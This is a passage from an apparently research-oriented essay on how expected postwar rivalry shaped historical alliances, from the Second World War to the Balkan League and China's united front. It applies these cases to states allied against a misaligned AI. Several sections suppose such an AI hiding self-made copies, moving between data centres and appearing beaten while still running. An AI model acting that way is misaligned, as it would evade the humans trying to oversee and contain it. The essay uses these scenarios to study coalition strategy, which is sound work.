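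In Washington, worry about Soviet power after the war was a reason to invade western Europe sooner. *British-American Plans and Soviet Expectations*, a chapter of the US Army's official history on ibiblio, records several such opinions from 1943. In March General Thomas Handy, a senior planner, suggested cutting aid to the Soviet Union and using the equipment for the second front. He wanted the United States to be strong enough at the peace table for others to respect its demands. In August a General Staff officer who was not responsible for strategy recommended sending as much force as possible to western Europe and urged, "Get to Berlin FIRST". The chief of staff, General George Marshall, also feared chaos in Europe if the western and Soviet advances did not keep pace with each other.

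These officers reasoned like the allies in Niou and Zeigler's model, who arm more heavily because they distrust each other. An American army in France could help the Soviet Union by fighting Germany, and it could also prepare the United States for postwar rivalry by giving it influence over the peace settlement.

Allies could also become more generous because they expected to deal with each other after the war. In *Kerr telegram to Churchill*, Kerr (1943), the British ambassador in Moscow, wrote that Britain would have to cooperate with Stalin "not only in the beating of Hitler" but in the years that followed. He therefore thought it essential to keep Stalin's confidence, even if that required considerable sacrifices.

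The scale of Lend-Lease, the American programme that supplied allies without immediate payment, is even stronger evidence against hold-up. Cargo shipped to the Soviet Union from the Western Hemisphere rose from about 2.5 million long tons in 1942 to 4.8 million in 1943. By the end of August 1943, American factories had supplied 6,514 aircraft for the Soviet Union, slightly more than the United States had promised by then, though the Soviets had received only 4,341. The United States gave the Soviet Union priority for munitions over every other ally and sometimes over American forces.

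American planners saw that their aid to the Soviet Union was strengthening a possible rival. In January 1943 an Army policy committee wanted to continue the aid only if the Soviet Union cooperated and confided in the United States. That spring some officers proposed a clause that would give American military observers the same access in the Soviet Union as Soviet observers had in the United States. Marshall advised against it because his priority was to help the Soviet Union as much as possible. According to the Army's history, the White House also refused to use Lend-Lease for bargaining.

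The hold-up argument circulated in Washington, but policymakers rejected it, partly out of self-interest. Fewer Americans had to fight while the Soviet army was fighting, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff believed that an invasion of Europe would become impracticable if the Soviet Union left the war with the German army essentially intact. A few days after Germany surrendered, the United States abruptly cut Lend-Lease to the Soviet Union, then partly reversed the order.

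The Soviet Union had even less chance to save its strength for a postwar contest, because the main German army was on its territory. About 27 million of its people died in the war. Its government could not have held back an army without risking defeat.

### What the allies kept from one another

Expected rivalry restricted information much more than supplies. During the battle for Stalingrad, the United States offered to send heavy bombers with American crews to bases in the Caucasus. Soviet leaders wanted the aircraft without the crews. In January 1943 Stalin refused to let an American general survey airfields in Siberia, which the United States hoped to use if the Soviet Union went to war with Japan. Soviet officials were reluctant even to report how well American equipment worked in combat.

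Stalin had reasons for secrecy that had little to do with postwar rivalry. His government distrusted all foreigners, and American surveyors in Siberia might have provoked Japan into attacking while Germany was still dangerous. But secrecy slowed joint operations. In October 1943 American officers proposed using Soviet bases to bomb Germany and exchanging more weather information. Soviet leaders agreed "in principle" within two days, but did not begin detailed talks until February 1944.

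Britain partly solved the problem of sharing secrets by giving Moscow some intelligence from decoded German messages while disguising the source. The Soviet Union could then use some of the information without learning how to read Britain's other intelligence.

Postwar motives are clearest in the development of the atomic bomb, where they first caused trouble between the United States and Britain. American officials suspected that Britain wanted the research partly for its postwar industry. In December 1942 Roosevelt agreed to give Britain only the information it could use during the war. According to the encyclopedia article *Quebec Agreement*, he accepted this limit even if it slowed the American project.

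Roosevelt and Churchill settled the quarrel in August 1943 with the *Quebec Agreement*. The two countries promised never to use the bomb against each other, and to use it against others or tell third parties about it only if both agreed. Britain also let the American president decide what industrial and commercial benefits it would receive after the war. By giving up its claim to a share of those benefits, Britain, the weaker partner, removed a reason for the United States to withhold help.

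The agreement did nothing to reassure the Soviet Union, which the two governments had not told about the project. Niels Bohr, a Danish physicist who advised the project, thought the governments should raise the subject with Moscow during the war. He published his wartime memoranda in *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950).

Bohr argued that an American lead in atomic weapons could not last, because the bomb would become easier to make. Other countries would then compete to build it in secret. To prevent this, each country would have to open its laboratories, factories and military preparations to the others, which none would do without a guarantee of common security. He thought the allies could best start discussing such a guarantee while they were still fighting together and before the bomb was ready. If the United States waited until it had the bomb, an offer to negotiate might look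 like coercion.

Bohr's proposal did not require the United States to hand over the design. In a second memorandum, in March 1945, he suggested asking each government only what it would do if the possibilities physicists already knew about became real. He hoped this would show how sincere the partners were before anyone gave up a secret.

Roosevelt listened to Bohr at length in August 1944. The next month, at Hyde Park, Roosevelt and Churchill rejected the idea of telling the world about the bomb in order to seek international control of it. Their agreement, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), also ordered steps to make sure that Bohr leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians". "Tube Alloys" was the British code name for the project.

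Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American wartime science and advised Roosevelt, understood Bohr to want Britain and the United States to control the bomb and keep the peace that way (*Bush's Memo of Conference*, 1944). Bohr's memorandum in fact called for universal agreement. Bush himself worried that an exclusive partnership with Britain would damage relations with the Soviet Union.

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at the Los Alamos laboratory, and other spies passed details of the atomic bomb project to Soviet intelligence. Stalin therefore knew that his allies were hiding their most important weapon from him. Secrecy gave the United States only temporary protection, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, using a design close to the American one.

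By 1945 American officials were writing openly about the bomb's value after the war. General Leslie Groves, who directed the bomb project, wrote in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945) that the United States would be much safer if it kept its lead. In July Stimson's *Reflections on the Basic Problems Which Confront Us* advised going slowly with any disclosure and exploring how the American head start could help bring political freedom to the Soviet Union.

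Still, this secrecy almost certainly did not delay Germany's defeat. Germany surrendered about ten weeks before the first atomic test, and telling Moscow would hardly have sped up the American project. Any harm it did was to the postwar peace. Roosevelt and Churchill never tested Stalin's intentions, so it is unclear whether Bohr's approach would have reduced Soviet suspicion or whether Stalin would have welcomed the talks while continuing to build a bomb.

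### Where the allies sent their armies and their aid

The Warsaw uprising is the strongest evidence that an ally put its postwar position ahead of the war effort. On 1 August 1944, as Soviet troops approached, the Polish Home Army, a resistance force loyal to the Polish government in exile in London, rose against the Germans. Stalin did not want that government to return. According to a Wilson Center document, he had told the American ambassador, Averell Harriman, in March that by the time the Soviet army liberated Poland, the government in exile would have changed or another government would have emerged. In July he had set up a rival Polish committee.

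The National WWII Museum's *The Allied Responses to the Warsaw Uprising of 1944* reports that historians generally agree Soviet troops could not have saved the Warsaw rising at first, because their armies were overstretched and a German counterattack had hit them east of the city. But by 8 August the local Soviet commander had drawn up a plan to attack Warsaw and cross the Vistula by 25 August. Marshal Georgy Zhukov approved the plan, but Stalin rejected it and sent greater resources to the Baltic and the Balkans.

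The Soviet refusal to help with supplies is harder to explain on military grounds. Stalin promised help on 9 August, but a few days later his government would not let American aircraft land on Soviet airfields after dropping arms on Warsaw. Harriman concluded in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Harriman) to the Secretary of State* that the refusal rested on "ruthless political considerations".

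On 17 August Harriman and the British ambassador appealed to Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister. In the Soviet record, *Meeting with the US Ambassador Harriman and the British Ambassador Kerr* (1944), Molotov called the rising an irresponsible adventure and complained of a Polish press campaign against the Soviet Union. Harriman warned that American crews would die needlessly if they had to fly without fighter escorts. Molotov then told him that Soviet commanders wanted to reconsider letting the Americans use airfields near Poltava, in Ukraine, from which American bombers had been attacking Germany.

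In mid-September the Soviet government agreed to help plan supplies. The Home Army surrendered on 2 October, after it had suffered about 20,000 casualties and about 150,000 civilians had died. Soviet troops did not take Warsaw until January.

Stalin's postwar aims probably did lead him to deny help to people who were killing Germans. How those aims affected Germany's defeat is less clear. The troops he sent to the Balkans gave him control of countries he wanted, but they also helped push Romania out of the war and deprived Germany of its main source of natural oil.

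The episode enraged both western governments, but neither reduced its effort against Germany. Churchill wanted to press Stalin harder, but Roosevelt declined to join him in a stronger message because he thought it would not help the wider war. The United States still wanted Soviet bases and troops for the war with Japan.

Churchill tried to settle some of the competition in Moscow in October 1944, when he proposed to Stalin that they divide influence in south-eastern Europe, including 90% for the Soviet Union in Romania and 90% for Britain in Greece. Wilson Center's *Record of Meeting at the Kremlin, Moscow, 9 October 1944* (1944) records him describing their disagreements as out of all proportion to "the greatness of the common struggle".

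The following day Molotov asked for more than the 50% share of influence in Hungary that Churchill had proposed. The Wilson Center's *Record of Meeting at the Kremlin, Moscow on 10 October 1944* (1944) shows that Stalin had instructed him to raise the matter because the Soviet army had lost many men there and would not understand an even split. In Ke and colleagues' second experiment, players who had contributed more than their partner may similarly have felt entitled to a larger share.

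Stalin kept out of Greece when British troops fought Communist-led forces there that December, and the International Churchill Society credits him with honouring the agreement. But *Churchill returns to Moscow* mentions evidence that Stalin had already decided not to intervene, so the agreement might have confirmed a division that both sides expected anyway. To secure Greece, Britain also sent divisions there from the front in Italy, which left fewer troops fighting Germany.

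The same motive could speed up an offensive. By late March 1945 the western armies had crossed the Rhine, and Churchill wanted them to reach Berlin before the Soviet army. General Dwight Eisenhower, the supreme commander, instead aimed farther south. He considered destroying the German army more important than taking a prestigious capital that already lay inside the agreed Soviet occupation zone. American leaders also feared a last stand in the Alps. On 2 April Marshall warned Roosevelt that German troops might still pose "a fairly formidable military task" there, as Weapons and Warfare's *Churchill, Roosevelt, and Stalin at the Yalta Conference, February 1945* recounts.

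Stalin told Eisenhower that Berlin had lost its importance, but he was preparing a huge attack on the city and had two of his marshals race to reach it. Nearly 80,000 Soviet soldiers died or went missing in the operation. Haste may have increased the losses, but it did not prolong the war. Eisenhower's decision and Stalin's conduct suggest that an agreement on how to divide territory can let an ally choose its targets for military reasons, though an ally may still not trust the agreement.

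Rivalry also hurried the end of the war with Japan. American commanders had long wanted Soviet help against Japan, but some American leaders wanted it less once the atomic bomb worked. Fleming's *The Cold War & Its Origins, 1917–1960* discusses the suspicion that the United States used the bomb partly to limit Soviet gains in East Asia. The historian Tsuyoshi Hasegawa argued in *Racing the Enemy* (2005) that the Americans were trying to end the war before the Soviet Union entered it, while Stalin was rushing to enter before it ended. Soviet troops attacked on 9 August 1945, three days after Hiroshima.

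### How the allies kept one another in the war

The greatest danger to the alliance was that one member would make a separate peace and leave the others to fight Germany. At Casablanca in January 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill announced that they would accept only unconditional surrender. They did this partly to assure Stalin, who was still waiting for the second front, that they would not make a deal with Hitler against Soviet interests. Roosevelt also wanted to prevent Germans from claiming later, as many had after 1918, that they had not really lost.

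Suspicion continued after the announcement. In the summer of 1943 Stalin recalled his ambassadors from London and Washington. The Army's history mentions "fleeting evidence" that the Soviet Union may have begun tentative peace talks with Germany around this time. *Québec Conference 1943 (QUADRANT)* records Stalin's complaint in August that his allies were making agreements with governments deserting Germany while treating him as a "passive third observer". Britain and the United States gave him little say in occupied Italy, and he later did the same to them in Romania.

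These fears surfaced again as Germany neared collapse. Between February and May 1945, American intelligence officers in Switzerland negotiated secretly with Karl Wolff, an SS general, about the surrender of German forces in Italy. Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Operation Sunrise Crossword* notes that most of the talks were held near Bern. The western allies told Moscow about the contact but refused to let Soviet officers take part in the preliminary talks. Molotov demanded that they break off the talks.

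In his *Message to F. Roosevelt* of 3 April 1945, Stalin accused his allies of having made a deal under which Marshal Albert Kesselring, the German commander in the west, would open the front to British and American troops. No such deal existed, but Stalin's fear had some basis. The CIA's *Memoranda for President Sunrise* include a report that Kesselring was willing to surrender in return for concessions.

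Roosevelt angrily denied the charge, but on the day he died he sent Stalin a message that treated the affair as a minor misunderstanding. On 20 April the western governments ordered their officers to stop the contact, partly because of the trouble with Moscow. They resumed it a week later, and the German forces in Italy stopped fighting on 2 May, so distrust may have delayed that surrender by several days. When Heinrich Himmler, head of the SS, offered to surrender only in the west, Churchill and Harry Truman, Roosevelt's successor, refused and informed Stalin.

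The demand for unconditional surrender probably helped the allies refuse such offers, because it was a simple rule and each of the three could check whether the others were following it. Critics have argued that it also gave Germans a reason to fight on. If so, the policy that helped the allies trust one another also lengthened the war, though Hitler's own refusal to surrender makes it hard to tell by how much.

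The allies had also promised each other particular things at Yalta, in Soviet Crimea, in February 1945. The promises fared very differently.

| Bargain made or confirmed at Yalta | What became of it |
|---|---|
| The Soviet Union would attack Japan two or three months after Germany's defeat and receive territory and rights in East Asia | It attacked after three months and took the territory |
| The allies would occupy agreed zones of Germany | By July 1945 western troops had left the parts of the Soviet zone they had captured, and they took over their sectors of Berlin |
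| The Soviet Union would join the United Nations | It became a founding member |
| Poland would have a broader government and free elections | A few politicians from outside the Soviet-backed government joined it, but the Communists rigged the election of 1947 |
| The allies would help freed countries to form representative governments | Within a month of the conference, Soviet pressure brought a Communist-led government to power in Romania |

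The allies kept the bargains that specified a clear action and gave each side something it wanted. The promises about Poland and other liberated countries depended on Soviet restraint in places the Soviet army already controlled, and contained words that the allies interpreted differently.

Harriman (1945) suggested in an April cable that Stalin and Molotov might have taken the West's acceptance of vague wording at Yalta as consent to their known plans for eastern Europe. He explained that "independent but friendly neighbor" and even "democracy" meant entirely different things to them than to the West. The vague agreement had let the allies go on fighting together, but each side then saw the other's conduct as a betrayal.

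### From victory to the Cold War

Relations worsened quickly after Germany surrendered. In June, Harriman told Truman that Stalin was gravely concerned about the previous three months (Harriman, 1945, *Paraphrase of Navy Cable June 8, 1945*). Churchill had already asked his planners to study a possible war against the Soviet Union, and they considered it far too risky. In 1946, United Nations talks on controlling atomic energy deadlocked, and the United States stopped most atomic cooperation even with Britain. In March 1947, Truman asked Congress for aid to Greece and Turkey and promised to support countries resisting Communist pressure.

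Historians disagree about whether the allies could have avoided this outcome. In the 1950s Herbert Feis and other orthodox historians mainly blamed Soviet expansion and thought the West had little choice but to resist it. Revisionists such as William Appleman Williams and Gabriel Kolko blamed American economic ambitions and thought a different American policy could have produced a better peace. John Lewis Gaddis, in *The United States and the Origins of the Cold War* (1972), gave more weight to insecurity and political pressure on both sides. After Soviet archives opened in the 1990s, he put more of the blame on Stalin. Geoffrey Roberts, in *Stalin's Wars* (2006), argued that Stalin wanted the alliance to continue but would not give up Soviet control in eastern Europe to preserve it.

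The dispute matters here because postwar rivalry can weaken a war effort only if the allies expect it. Some American officers predicted a struggle with the Soviet Union as early as 1943, but Roosevelt planned for cooperation, and Stalin may have too. If both leaders thought they had a good chance of remaining partners, we can learn little from their alliance about how allies would fight if they were sure they would become enemies.

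### The effect on the war and on the peace

Expected rivalry probably did little to hinder the defeat of Germany. The United States sent huge amounts of aid, the Soviet Union kept fighting despite enormous losses, and neither they nor Britain left the war early. The clearest harms were delays in sharing information and bases, the British troops sent to Greece, a few days lost in Italy, and the help that Stalin withheld from the Warsaw uprising. Some of these also had other causes. But rivalry added to the effort against Germany in other ways, through the American plans to land in France with more force and the race to Berlin.

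This verdict is limited because nobody can observe how hard the same governments would have fought if they had trusted one another completely. Britain might have agreed to land in France in 1943. But the documents do allow a direct test of the hold-up argument. During the years when aid mattered most, Roosevelt's government rejected American proposals to make Lend-Lease depend on Soviet cooperation.

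Rivalry harmed the postwar peace much more than it harmed the wartime alliance. The secrecy over the bomb, the quarrel over Warsaw and the vague promises about Poland each gave the victors reasons to distrust one another later. Much of the harm fell on people who had no say in the alliance, especially Poles.

Friction grew as victory became certain, though not steadily. One of the worst moments came in the summer of 1943, when Stalin still faced most of the German army and complained that his allies were doing too little. The allies drew closer from that autumn, and at Tehran they agreed on the invasion of France. Their later quarrels were more often about who would govern the countries they freed. In his cable of April 1945, Harriman explained that until recently the disputes had been "relatively small compared to their contribution to the war". Now that Germany was nearly beaten, he wanted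 to be firmer with the Soviets. The common danger had made each ally tolerate a lot from the others, even though they remained rivals.

### How a war against a misaligned AI would differ

The alliance could succeed with so little trust partly because its members fought far apart. The Army's history notes that close collaboration with the Soviet Union was perhaps not necessary before the autumn of 1943, since both sides could fight hard on their own fronts. The United States and China might not be able to fight separately against an AI that moved between their data centres. They would have to share information about compromised systems from the first days, and the wartime allies guarded information more closely than anything else.

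The atomic bomb was also unnecessary for beating Germany, so hiding it from Stalin did not hurt the war effort. Against a misaligned AI, the most useful weapon might be one that each ally would want to keep to itself, such as its best AI models for finding and containing the misaligned one. Keeping those models secret could then cause the allies to lose the war, as well as damage the peace.

Finally, the wartime allies quarrelled most openly about the peace when Germany had little chance of recovering, and they could see on a map how much territory it still held. But an AI might appear beaten while hidden copies were still running. If the allies against it began to treat each other as the main danger at that point, they could give it time to recover.

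## When other winning coalitions have broken apart

The alliance against Hitler is a single case, and its leaders may not have expected to become enemies. Of the 26 coalitions that have won wars since 1815, 12 had at least two members that later fought each other, according to Julianne Phillips and Scott Wolford in *Collective Deterrence in the Shadow of Shifting Power* (2021). Their study follows Wolford's article on winning coalitions and postwar peace, *The Problem of Shared Victory* (2017).

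That is 46% of winning coalitions, but the rate for any two allies could be much lower. A coalition of four contains six pairs. If each pair independently had a 10% chance of a later war, at least one pair would fight 47% of the time. We also can't tell from the count alone whether the former partners fought over what they had won together.

Austria and Prussia took the duchies of Schleswig and Holstein from Denmark in 1864, quarrelled over how to run them, and went to war with each other in 1866. Davis quotes the political scientist Stephen Walt, who listed this case as evidence that victorious coalitions tend to disintegrate. Walt's list also includes Britain and France after the First World War, which disagreed about Germany throughout the 1920s but didn't fight each other. Scholars who write that coalitions "collapse" may therefore mean anything from war between the members to cooler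 relations.

Some alliances may last because they serve several purposes, an explanation Davis takes from Celeste Wallander and Robert Keohane. An alliance that also manages disputes among its members is still useful after the enemy has gone, and it is easier to maintain than it was to create. States that had to unite against a misaligned AI within weeks would have little time to build such an alliance.

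### When a beaten enemy keeps the victors together

In Phillips and Wolford's model, a victor that is growing stronger than another may later be tempted to overturn the postwar settlement, which is the commitment problem Powell described. But a war between the victors would give the defeated side a chance to recover what it lost. If that side is still powerful, both victors have a reason to keep their promises, even when they would otherwise fight.

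The historical record fits the model. Shifts of power within a winning coalition are associated with a higher probability of war between its members, but only when the defeated side is not too powerful. The record includes only 26 coalitions, so a few more or fewer wars could change this result.

Extending the earlier example from Powell illustrates how small a threat might be enough. A and B have promised to split spoils of 100 evenly. A war between them would destroy a fifth of the spoils, and A's chance of winning it is about to rise from 50% to 80%. Suppose also that if they fight, the defeated enemy has some chance of recovering and taking everything. This illustration is not Phillips and Wolford's own.

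| Enemy's chance of recovering if A and B fight | What B expects from attacking now | Most B keeps if it waits | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 36 | B attacks |
| 5% | 38 | 39.2 | A demands more and B gives way |
| 10% | 36 | 42.4 | A demands more and B gives way |
| 25% | 30 | 50 | The even split holds |

A chance of about 4% is enough to stop B from attacking, and a chance of about 22% is enough to protect the even split.

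In the example, B does better when the enemy survives in some strength, because the enemy restrains A. In a war against a misaligned AI, a weaker ally that understood this would have a reason not to defeat the AI completely. The weaker power in Acemoglu and his colleagues' model had a similar reason not to start fighting at all.

The example also assumes that the enemy stays quiet while the victors are at peace. Defeated states often do so for at least some years, but an AI that could copy itself and hide probably would not. Sparing it would therefore be much riskier than sparing a defeated neighbour. Uncertainty about whether they had found every copy might keep the allies together more safely than sparing the AI would, because each might still need the other's help for years after the last known attack.

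### Whether coalitions fight below their strength

These figures describe what allies did after winning, not whether expecting a later war reduced their effort in the earlier one.

Brenton Kenkel and Kristopher Ramsay address effort more directly in *The Effective Power of Military Coalitions* (2025). They argue that a coalition's power depends on its members' effort as well as their resources. Because partners free-ride and compete with one another, a coalition's power is not the sum of its members' power. They modeled how coalitions bargain and fight, then estimated the model's parameters from data on how international disputes escalated and ended, a method called structural estimation. They found that the size of a country's population and economy mattered more for military effectiveness than its type of government or geopolitical position.

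The method lets them simulate disputes that never happened. They used it to test the claim that an earlier American entry would have made a substantial difference in both world wars, even if the other allies had done less in response. But structural estimation starts from assumptions about how states decide. It can show how much effort a model with selfish partners implies, but the data can't show how hard an ally would have fought if it had trusted its partner. Competition is also only one of the two reasons Kenkel and Ramsay give, alongside free-riding.

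Wolford's book *The Politics of Military Coalitions* is more optimistic. According to its publisher's summary, it presents data showing that coalitions are "very often more (if sometimes less) than the sum of their parts". The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because much of the book is about threats and crises, in which a coalition can achieve its aims without a battle.

Morey (2018) examined all wars since 1816 and found that coalitions are more successful when their members surrender more control to the coalition. In the First World War, the western allies kept their forces under national control for more than three years. They gave the French general Ferdinand Foch the task of coordinating them only during Germany's great offensive in the spring of 1918. An ally that expects its partner to become a rival has a reason to refuse to share control, so expected rivalry could plausibly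 weaken a war effort in this way. The correlation does not prove that sharing control causes success, because allies who trust each other may both share command and fight better for other reasons.

An ally can also leave the war entirely. The political scientist Alex Weisiger studied when states abandon their coalition partners, and he found evidence that they are more likely to do so when the fighting goes badly for them and when they fight alone. Bulgaria, Germany's smallest partner in the First World War, faced both conditions. German and Austro-Hungarian units had left Macedonia to fight elsewhere, and in September 1918 French and Serbian troops led an attack that routed the Bulgarian army. Bulgaria then asked for a ceasefire (Stevenson 2018, *The Ending of World War I*).

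Neither of Weisiger's conditions involves a dispute over the spoils. If the same pattern held in a war against an AI, the ally most likely to drop out would be one whose networks were failing while its partner's still worked. Prompt help would then do more to keep that ally in the war than promises about the postwar settlement.

### Stopping early in 1918

Germany's larger enemies were tempted to do the opposite and stop while they were winning. Lloyd George, the British prime minister, had demanded a knockout blow in 1916, and by the autumn of 1918 Allied generals had begun to plan a march on Berlin. But on 11 November Britain, France and the United States granted Germany an armistice without having invaded it.

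In *The First World War ended with a whimper, not a bang* (The Monkey Cage, 2018), Wolford attributes the Allies' decision to stop fighting in 1918 partly to rivalry among the victors. He argues that Britain and France feared the growing power of the United States. They could claim most of the credit for beating Germany if the war ended that year, and so keep their empires and collect their spoils. Fighting on into 1919 would make them more dependent on American money and troops and give President Woodrow Wilson a larger say in the peace.

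For example, suppose an armistice now would secure gains worth 80 and total victory next year would secure 100. If Britain and France can take three quarters of the gains now but only half next year, they get 60 by stopping and 50 by fighting on. They would rather stop even if they suffered no losses in another year of war.

The balance within the coalition was changing fast. American military personnel in France rose from some 250,000 in March 1918 to nearly two million in November, while the British force there was set to shrink from 59 divisions to about 35. Stevenson agrees that London and Paris feared that a victory in 1919 would look like an American triumph. He adds that Wilson feared that a complete German defeat would end British and French dependence on American help. Both sides therefore had a reason to stop fighting, even though the Europeans thought that continuing would strengthen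 American influence and Wilson thought it might weaken it.

Other motives may have been just as important. The US treasury secretary warned that the war was becoming too expensive, France was running out of soldiers, and Lloyd George worried that British troops in Germany would pick up revolutionary ideas. Foch thought that tens of thousands more French deaths would bring only uncertain political gains. The allies were still prepared to continue if they had to, and *'Ambushed by Victory'* (McCrae, 2014) documents their serious joint planning for a campaign in 1919. The armistice became possible because Germany collapsed, though fear of American power probably made it more attractive.

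Stopping was fairly safe because the terms left Germany unable to resume the war. Germany gave up all its submarines and its most modern battleships, abandoned much of its heavy equipment and let the allies occupy the west bank of the Rhine. Stevenson even thinks a second world war could have been avoided if the victors had stayed united to enforce the disarmament clauses of the peace treaty.

Allies fighting a misaligned AI could not measure its remaining strength by counting weapons such as submarines. If they stopped after removing 80% of it, they might lose everything rather than just gain less. An ally that was losing ground to its partner would still be tempted to stop early, and would have a motive to believe early reports that the AI was beaten.

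### The Balkan League

In 1912 Bulgaria, Serbia, Greece and Montenegro formed an alliance to drive the Ottoman Empire out of most of its remaining European territory. They all knew they might fall out over Macedonia, which Bulgaria, Serbia and Greece wanted. That March, Serbia and Bulgaria secretly agreed on how to divide it. Much of it would go to Bulgaria, and the Russian tsar would decide who got a contested zone in the north-west. Bulgaria and Greece made no agreement about territory.

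The war began in October, and within about six weeks the Bulgarians had pushed the main Ottoman army back to the last line of defences before Constantinople, the Serbs had taken much of Macedonia, and the Greeks had entered the port of Salonica.

Rivalry influenced where the allies fought. The Greek crown prince, who commanded the army, wanted to advance north towards Monastir, but Prime Minister Eleftherios Venizelos ordered him to Salonica because the Bulgarians were heading there too. A Bulgarian division arrived just after the city had surrendered to the Greeks. Both armies were sent there partly because of this rivalry, though taking a major port also helped defeat the Ottomans.

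The allies also kept helping each other after they began to quarrel. In March 1913, Serbian troops and heavy guns helped Bulgaria capture the fortress city of Adrianople, which Bulgaria, not Serbia, was to keep.

The agreement on Macedonia failed because the allies' gains from the war differed from what they had expected. Austria-Hungary and Italy insisted on an independent Albania, which deprived Serbia of the Adriatic coast it had conquered. Serbia then wanted to keep more of Macedonia than the agreement allowed. It argued that it had done more in the war than it had promised, and that Bulgaria had done less. The Ottomans signed a peace treaty on 30 May 1913, and two days later Serbia and Greece allied against Bulgaria. At the end of June, Bulgaria attacked both.

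Romania and the Ottoman Empire joined the war against Bulgaria, which lost within weeks and kept only a small part of Macedonia. The Ottomans had been too weak to frighten the victors into staying together, but they were able to recover Adrianople once the victors fought each other.

### Nationalists and Communists against Japan

The Chinese Nationalists, led by Chiang Kai-shek, and the Communists had been fighting a civil war for most of a decade when they agreed to resist Japan together. Chiang considered an alliance only after two of his own generals kidnapped him in December 1936, and the united front, as the alliance was known, took shape after Japan's full-scale invasion in July 1937. The Communist forces became the Eighth Route Army and the New Fourth Army, nominally under Nationalist command. Mao Zedong, the Communist leader, later attributed his success in the civil war to "allying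 with your less eminent enemy to fight off your most immediate threat" (quoted in Niou and Zeigler).

The Nationalists and Communists cooperated at first, but by 1939 their troops were clashing as the Communists expanded behind Japanese lines. The Nationalists blockaded the main Communist base in the north-west with a force commonly estimated at several hundred thousand men, who were then unavailable to fight Japan.

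The worst clash came in January 1941. The Nationalists had ordered the Communists' New Fourth Army to move north of the Yangtze River. Its headquarters column of about 9,000 people was still south of the river when a Nationalist force many times larger surrounded it in the mountains of Anhui province. After about a week of fighting, most of the column had been killed or captured. Chiang's government declared the New Fourth Army disbanded, but the Communists rebuilt it under new commanders. Neither side formally ended the alliance, because each still needed to appear to be fighting Japan rather than other Chinese.

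Rivalry between the Nationalists and the Communists plainly harmed their war against Japan, because soldiers who could have fought the Japanese guarded against or killed one another instead. The Communists' restraint in fighting Japan is harder to interpret. They mostly avoided large battles, which preserved their strength for later, but an army with few heavy weapons had good reason to fight as guerrillas anyway. When they did launch a large offensive in 1940, Japanese reprisals devastated the areas they controlled. The Nationalists fought most of the major battles and suffered the great majority of China's military casualties, so they did not merely wait for the civil war.

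By 1945 the Communists had a regular army of roughly 900,000, up from tens of thousands when the alliance began. Full-scale civil war resumed the next year, and the Communists won it in 1949.

The alliances in China and the Balkans both contained rivals who distrusted each other from the start, but the rivalry affected the common war very differently. I think the main reason is how each ally could secure the spoils. In the Balkans an army gained land by taking it from the Ottomans before a partner did, so an ally that wanted more land had to attack the enemy. In China the prize was control of the whole country, which would go to whoever still had a strong army after Japan left, so every division lost against Japan made that prize harder to win. The length of the war also mattered, because the Balkan allies had only weeks to obstruct each other before the Ottomans were close to defeat.

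After December 1941, the Chinese allies could also work against each other and still expect the United States to defeat Japan. Allies against an AI would have no such outside power to rely on.

### Alliances that never formed

These cases include only alliances that states were willing to join. Wolford describes military cooperation as a transaction, in which a state weighs the military help it would get from a partner against what it must give in return. The partner, which may want money, influence over the spoils or a say in strategy, weighs what it is offered against the drawbacks of joining. If two states fear the aftermath so much that they can't agree on terms, they never form a coalition, so they don't appear in a list of coalitions.

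A list of winning coalitions also omits the alliances that lost or never formed. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 pairs of states each face a common enemy, and half of the pairs expect to fight each other afterwards. Of the pairs that don't expect to fight, 80% ally, and 60% of those alliances win. Of the pairs that do, only 30% ally, and 40% of those alliances win. A historian who studied only the winners would find 24 alliances that didn't expect a later fight and 6 that did, and might conclude that expected rivalry is rare and does little harm. The same bias would arise whenever fear of the aftermath keeps alliances from forming or makes them lose.

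Fear of what would follow victory may have contributed to Turkey's refusal to join the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. The United States wanted to send troops through Turkey to open a northern front, and offered billions of dollars in aid. Turkish leaders worried, among other things, that the war would end with a Kurdish state on their border. In March the Turkish parliament narrowly failed to approve the plan. Most Turks also opposed the war for other reasons, so this fear was at most part of the explanation.

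Selection can also work in the other direction. Niou and Zeigler point out that Russia and the Ottoman Empire had fought each other ten times before they allied in 1833. The Ottomans accepted the alliance because an Egyptian army was advancing on them. Bitter rivals may ally mainly when the enemy is so dangerous that they have no choice, and they will then try unusually hard. A historian who looked only at such alliances would overestimate how well rivals cooperate against a lesser threat.

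Whether an alliance forms, and so appears in the historical record, may depend on how unequal the partners are. In an example from Niou and Zeigler, two players each have 30% of all resources and a third has 40%. One of the smaller players can ally with its equal, with a 50% risk of a breakup, or with the larger player, with a 25% risk. By the model's formulas, it expects about 15% more from allying with its equal, because a breakup with the stronger partner would be so much worse. If states reason this way, the historical record underrepresents alliances between weak states and strong ones they distrust. Many weak countries have joined strong partners in the past, but they were probably the ones with the least to fear, so a country far behind in AI might still hesitate to join the leading power against a misaligned system.

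## What allies would compete for after defeating a misaligned AI

The victors in most wars compete for something that the loser owned, such as land or colonies. After a war against a misaligned AI, many of the most valuable spoils would be things that the allies already had or could soon build. An ally could come out ahead simply by rebuilding faster than its partner. The allies might compete for:

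- Computing capacity. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect a country's power to depend on how capable its AI systems are and how many advanced chips it has to run them. The war might destroy far more chips in one country than in the other.
- What the defeated AI leaves behind. This would include its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and perhaps its weapon designs and scientific discoveries. After Germany's defeat, the United States and the Soviet Union both took German rocket engineers to work on their own missiles.
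- The lead in aligned AI, meaning AI that does what its makers want.
- The power to set rules, such as who may train powerful models and who inspects whom.
- Resources beyond Earth. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the planet, according to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a speculative essay from a research organisation.

How hard the allies competed for these gains would depend on how large the gains were, whether the allies could divide them, and whether the ally that won them could keep them for good. It would also depend on how fast small leads grew and how completely the allies had defeated the AI.

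### Whether the gains would satisfy everyone

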